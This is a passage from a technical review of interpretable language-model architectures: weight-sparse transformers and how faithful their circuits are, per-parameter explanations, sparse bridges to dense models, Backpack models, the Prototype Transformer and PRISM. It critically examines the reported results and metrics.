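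With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, both prediction and readability improve, because the model has more places to put its connections and needs fewer per neuron. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

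### Does a pruned circuit match the model?

The search for a small circuit can also produce one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns, this time counted in nodes, but the advantage was weaker on a task about question marks. Several tests then cast doubt on the circuits:

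- A nonsense task. Drori asked for circuits that output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no model had learned to do. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
- Missing attention. In the complete model, one head attends strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and gets the right answer another way.
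- Changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model.
- Poor generalization. Some prompts mention two people, and the pronoun should match the first. In the prompts for finding circuits, the two always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this and were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average in those cases.

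Freezing many nodes at once makes such results possible. If two groups of nodes normally push the output in opposite directions, the search can remove whichever combination leaves the answer correct. In a reply to the post, another researcher recommends freezing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

Drori mostly froze nodes at zero instead of at their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that they may be less faithful. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not necessarily to sparse training. It weakens the 16-fold figure more than the bracket explanation, because the figure depends on that search, while the explanation correctly predicted mistakes in the full model.

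The result of comparing circuits between models also depends on how the comparison is made. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero, to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. Much of the apparent overlap between the attention heads used by a dense and a sparse model came from how ties were broken. Many heads had tied scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule chose the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

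### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid searching for circuits is to ask what each connection does across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
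3. Score each rule with two checks and keep the best.

The first check, recovery, restores the removed weight only where the rule applies and measures the fraction of the loss increase that this reverses. The second, the inverse, measures the same fraction when the weight is restored everywhere else. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a rule that applied to every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

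Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one of the OpenAI models, as well as a sparse model from Drori and its dense control, which has the same architecture. They added Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model, as a second control. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. In the last column, a rule counts only if its average score over ten new samples of text passed reliably.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
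|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest test widens the relative gap, because the rules for dense models often worked only on particular samples. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The order of the models matters more than the exact percentages, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 points but never changed the order.

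Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. A dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to explain reliably. The sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size, though few weights in the dense models had large effects.

According to the paper, the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this count includes the weights that are zero. If 99% of weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a rule, 99.15% count as explained, and almost all of those are connections that don't exist.

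The rules do reveal detail that a neuron's overall activity hides. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98. Allowing rules to use up to eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before. Weights that respond to meaning or to distant context would fail this test even if they had a simple purpose. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

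### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A concept layer like Steerling's needs far less. Sparse models need much of their extra computing power because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On the widely used H100 chip, the units built for solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and that nobody will train a leading model this way.

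The evidence also comes from easy cases. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carry information in how active they are, so a complete explanation has to cover their level of activity as well as whether they are active. Circuits for complex behaviour in a more capable model could be too large for people to read.

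A sparse model could help explain an ordinary model rather than replace it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with a bridge at each layer. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs mixtures in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and it rewards the sparse model and the bridges when the output matches the dense model's.

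Researchers can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's node for quotation mark type to "single". The translated change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In the other test, they changed a node so that a line ending in `return True` looked like one ending in `while True`, which needs a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less.

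Both models had only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. The tests are a form of steering in which the direction comes from a sparse model instead of a difference in means. They show that the translated direction affects the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model computes its answer with a matching circuit.

For leading models, Gao and colleagues propose bridging only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because explaining less would take fewer resources. If this worked for abstention, it could show which parts of a model detect a missing answer and how they connect to the decision to decline, which a direction alone can't show.

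### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

A year later, sparse models still need far more compute and are still limited in size, according to a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Drori's code trains them about three times as fast, but that offsets little of the extra compute, which is a factor of 100 or more. Other researchers have tried making something else sparse, or starting from a model that has already been trained.

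Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix in an existing model with the product of two sparse matrices. Each number passed between the two matrices becomes a unit that has few connections on either side and that researchers can switch off. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model that they trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training the sparse model.

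That comparison leaves out the original training of GPT-2, though this hardly matters to someone who wants to explain an existing model. A bigger limitation is that about 32% of the weights remained, far more than the 0.1% in the sparsest OpenAI models. The method also works on larger models, up to Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, but on those Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time.

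In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) remove links between tokens instead of weights. They add a gate to each possible attention link and train the model to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a set loss. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the tasks they examined, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges between components. This makes it easier to see where information moves, but the MLPs that process it at each position are still as dense as before.

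Gao and colleagues suggested combining sparse weights with experts, which are separate small networks. A model uses only a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses experts without sparse weights. Each layer has 768 experts and uses 38 per token. Each expert reads the whole vector but can change only one of its 768 numbers, and no two experts in a layer change the same number.

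With about the same computation per token, this model predicted text slightly better than a dense one, with a loss of 2.417 against 2.452. A standard model with experts, which can all write anywhere, reached 2.22, so keeping the outputs separate made predictions worse. But it also made the individual numbers easier to describe. Mankash and colleagues scored how well a description of each number fitted new text, compared with descriptions of other numbers. Their model scored 0.523, the dense model 0.375 and the standard model with experts 0.268. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, so the new design made the numbers about as easy to describe without a separate tool.

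They also used these numbers for gated steering towards safety refusal. A detector reads 15 of them to flag hazardous requests. When it flags one, the method adds a fixed pattern, copied from a single example of a refusal, to seven numbers. The first token of the model's reply was then typical of a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure in the dense model worked for only 2 hazardous requests. But the test covers only that first token, and Kazei's experiments with Qwen3 showed that a model can begin as if to decline and then answer anyway.

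## Can predictions be built from prototypes or word senses?

Three other designs pass information through a set of learned vectors whose roles nobody specifies in advance. Researchers name the vectors only after training, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B's unknown concepts. These designs need neither a list of concepts drawn up before training, like the one Steerling-8B depends on, nor the removal of nearly all the weights, as in OpenAI's sparse models.

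### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, introduced a model that gives each token in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors. These aren't dictionary senses. For "science", one sense favours "fiction" and "denial" as words to come, another "replication" and "citation", and a third "experiments" and "clones". A token has the same sense vectors in every text. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

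o = Σ α(j, ℓ) × C(j, ℓ), over every token j and sense ℓ

Here C(j, ℓ) is a sense vector and α(j, ℓ) is its weight, which depends on the whole text and is never negative. The score of each possible next token is the dot product of o with that token's own vector. Each sense therefore adds the same list of scores in every text, multiplied by its weight in that text.

This lets researchers edit a word everywhere at once. Hewitt and colleagues edited "MacBook" so that the model would associate it with HP instead of Apple. Suppose the vectors for "Apple", "HP" and "laptop" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and one sense of "MacBook" is (2, 0, 1). Its projection onto "Apple" is 2, so the edit subtracts twice the "Apple" vector and adds twice the "HP" vector, which gives (0, 2, 1).

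| Next word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 0 |
| HP | 0 | 2 |
| laptop | 1 | 1 |

If this sense has a weight of 0.5 in context, every score in the table halves, but the scores are still swapped. In a real model the vectors overlap, so the edit would also change the scores of words related to either company. Hewitt and colleagues' edited model continued a sentence about the MacBook with a passage on HP's computing strategy, but they published only a few such samples.

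A second edit, measured more carefully, reduced gender bias. Sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carries a gender stereotype. On prompts like "My CEO said that", the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other, where a ratio of 1 would mean no bias. Setting sense 10 of the job title to zero lowered the ratio to 2.88, and reducing it by an amount fitted to each job lowered the ratio to 2.16. The sense therefore causes much of the bias, but not all of it. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the job title's input vector lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

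The design needs extra parameters. A Backpack with 170 million parameters had a perplexity of 20.1, about the same as the 20.2 of a transformer with 124 million. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better, and a model choosing evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. The Backpack scored 76.3% on a grammar test, below the transformer's 81.9%. Hewitt and colleagues were unable to train larger versions.

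A reader can see the weights but not how they were chosen, because a complete 124-million-parameter transformer computes them. For example, adding "not" to a sentence doesn't change the senses of its other words, so the transformer has to detect the negation and change the weights. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

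### Prototypes in place of attention

The Prototype Transformer puts its readable vectors inside every layer. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention with 32 channels per layer. Each channel has a learned vector, its prototype:

1. Write. The model compares each token's vector with the 32 prototypes and divides the token among the channels by similarity. The shares add up to 1.
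2. Average. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote to it, giving less weight to older tokens.
3. Read. The model compares the current token with the prototypes and adds a weighted mix of the channels to the residual stream.

Channels reduce the weight of earlier tokens at different rates. If a channel multiplies a token's weight by 0.9 at every step, the weight halves about every 6.6 tokens. One channel with a half-life of 5 tokens responds to phrases like "in the", and another with a half-life of 12 responds to descriptions of change, such as "converted to".

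With so few channels, storing unrelated meanings in the same one blurs them together, which should push each channel to specialize. To test this, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most activated each prototype and asked it to identify and rate their themes. They did the same for an ordinary transformer modelled on Meta's Llama, and for random sentences:

| Source of the texts | Main theme stands out (1 to 10) | Texts with the main theme (of 10) | Unrelated themes |
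|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The prototypes are much more coherent than random sentences, but they average nearly four themes each, far from one concept per prototype. Their lead over the autoencoder is small and may depend on the choice of features. Yordanov and colleagues used the 32 features per layer whose activity varied most, which they say favours the autoencoder, but this could do the opposite if features active on many kinds of text are less specific. The ratings also don't cover how a prototype behaves on texts that activate it less strongly.

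The largest Prototype Transformer has 12 layers and was trained on a dataset of 250 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. It did worse than the ordinary transformer on perplexity (29.5 against 25.8, where lower is better) and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (an average of 67.6 against 71.6). However, a language model used to judge samples of their text rated the Prototype Transformer's better. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length, so it became faster than the ordinary transformer at about 32,000 tokens. But the channels seem to limit how much context it can use. In a smaller version, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary transformer improved slightly.

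The ordinary feed-forward network in every layer is still unreadable. So is each channel's content, which is an average of vectors that the name of the channel's prototype doesn't describe.

### Switching off a named prototype

If a prototype's name is accurate, switching off its channel should make related words less likely. Yordanov and colleagues tested this with a prototype they call "female". In a sentence chosen because it activated the prototype most strongly, blocking writing to the channel lowered the probability of "women" from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative fall of 16.6%. Over the five sentences they tested for "women", the average fall was 3.1%, and in two of them the probability rose. Blocking reading from the channel should also disconnect it, but this raised the probability in the first sentence by 7.6%.

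The results for "COVID" are weaker than the published summary suggests. Yordanov and colleagues found a COVID prototype in each of three models trained from different random starting weights, and they report that the word's probability fell by 4.5% on average. But for each sentence, this average uses only the most negative result from the three models. In the published results, the average change for each model was +0.2%, −0.6% and −0.1%, and the largest single change was a rise of 27%. The evidence is stronger for "New Zealand", where the probability of "Zealand" fell in all four test sentences, by 10% on average.

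Perplexity on the test sentences mostly changed by less than 1%. Yordanov and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits are precise, but perplexity would also change little if the edited channel mattered little.

### Prototypes tied to training text

Nothing links the Prototype Transformer's prototypes to particular training examples. PRISM, a design from Guide Labs and Harvard, adds that link. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, took the idea from image classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to similar training images. PRISM splits the vector z that leaves the last transformer layer, as Steerling does:

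1. Measure the cosine similarity between z and each prototype, and set negative values to zero. The largest model has 16,384 prototypes.
2. Keep the highest similarities, 32 in that model, and set the rest to zero. Call them aᵢ.
3. Multiply each remaining prototype pᵢ by its aᵢ and add up the results. The residual r is whatever is left of z.

The score of token y, whose output vector is W(y), is then

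score(y) = Σ aᵢ(pᵢ · W(y)) + r · W(y)

As in Steerling, the residual makes this sum exact whatever the prototypes are. Two extra training losses make the prototypes meaningful. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar token vector in the current batch, and the other pulls each token vector towards its most similar prototype. The prototypes therefore end up near the centres of clusters of real contexts and aren't copies of single examples.

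For instance, a small PRISM model trained on children's stories was given the text "it can be fixed with a little" and predicted the next word. One prototype raised the score of "bit", another raised the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raised the scores of "love", "care" and "effort". A search then finds the training passages where the same prototypes were most active.

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size, each trained on 10 billion tokens from one of two collections of web text. They measured accuracy as the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

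| Parameters and text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760 million, FineWeb | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

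PRISM's perplexity is 5% to 15% higher. Ley and Adebayo (2025) put the gap within 5% in an earlier announcement, *PRISM*, but they measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. For the 350-million-parameter models in the table, a 4.4% higher loss means a 13% higher perplexity. The accuracy gaps look small partly because models of this size barely beat guessing on some of the tests.

PRISM and the ordinary model nearly tied at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb. This isn't clear evidence that the performance gap shrinks with size, because that PRISM model also had twice as many prototypes as the smaller ones and used far fewer at a time. On Nemotron, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 10 billion. However, PRISM adds little computation, and its largest model trains at 97% of the ordinary model's speed.

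### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Finding passages that activate the same prototypes shows resemblance, as Steerling's search does. Whether a passage influenced the prediction is a separate question. Researchers usually estimate influence as

influence = g(prediction) · H⁻¹g(example)

The two g terms are the gradients of the loss on the prediction and on the training example, and H describes the curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate exactly.

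PRISM makes the calculation smaller by counting only influence that passes through the prototypes. Each training token activates only a few prototypes, so researchers can store a short record for every token in advance. In the fastest version, a training token can affect a prediction only through prototypes that both activate. If the prediction activates prototypes 1, 4 and 9 and the training token activates 4 and 20, only prototype 4 connects them.

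On a 124-million-parameter model, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established approximation that works with the parameters of the full model. Without the stored records, the same calculation was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the gain comes from the records. The fast version kept roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. Its rankings also overlapped with EK-FAC's, though Ley and colleagues don't treat EK-FAC's rankings as the correct ones.

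These tests used only five prompts. They show that the method is fast and agrees fairly well with other estimates, but not that the highest-ranked passages caused the prediction. Testing that would require retraining the model without those passages to see whether the prediction changed, which Ley and colleagues leave to future work. Retraining would also change the transformer layers that determine which prototypes become active, and the prototype score doesn't account for that effect.

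### Does PRISM use the prototypes in the way they appear?

PRISM's prototypes affect its output by construction. A reader also wants to know whether the name of a prototype explains that effect. Ley and colleagues removed either all the prototypes or the residual from small models trained on children's stories, with and without the two clustering losses:

| | Without clustering | With clustering |
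|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Increase when prototypes are removed | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Increase when the residual is removed | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Similarity of prototypes to real token vectors | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Both models depend heavily and almost equally on their prototypes, but only one model's prototypes lie close to real contexts. The removal test therefore can't show that readable prototypes matter more than unreadable ones. The clustered model also depends on the residual, since removing it raises perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6.

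Clustering can make prototypes more coherent. In a sentence about a "big, yummy cake", the prototype that contributed most to "cake" in the model without clustering favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The two models predict text about equally well, so a model doesn't need coherent prototypes to predict well, but training can produce them without making predictions much worse.

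A name based on the words a prototype favours describes its actual effect on the scores. A name based on the retrieved passages is less certain, because the model's measure of similarity may not match a person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) pointed out this mismatch in image models. According to a later survey, *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers still don't consider prototype-based image models a valuable alternative to post-hoc methods.

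The largest intervention on named prototypes aimed to reduce sexual content. Ley and colleagues flagged 86 prototypes in the 16,384-prototype model because the words they favoured matched a keyword list, then subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions as the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a judge's average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of writing quality. Among the 555 texts that had originally scored 2, the average fell to 0.14. That drop exaggerates the effect, because only about 1% of ordinary texts scored 2, so new samples from the same prompts would probably have scored lower even without the intervention.

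The flagged prototypes give some control over the topic. But subtracting a contribution once would cancel it, so subtracting it five times is closer to steering than to removal. Ley and colleagues also don't report what happens if they subtract 86 random prototypes, or lower the scores of the same keywords directly. Without those comparisons, it is unclear how much more control the prototypes give than a list of discouraged words would.

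In another experiment, Ley and colleagues trained a small add-on to raise or lower the prototypes already active in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the same procedure with sparse autoencoder features. When the model was asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the add-on changed its answer from "white light" to "heat" by lowering a prototype for colour and raising ones for electricity and heat. These results show that the prototypes carry useful information that the model was underusing. How the model chose "white light" in the first place is still unexplained, because 48 ordinary transformer layers determine which prototypes are active. They propose putting prototypes inside those layers too.
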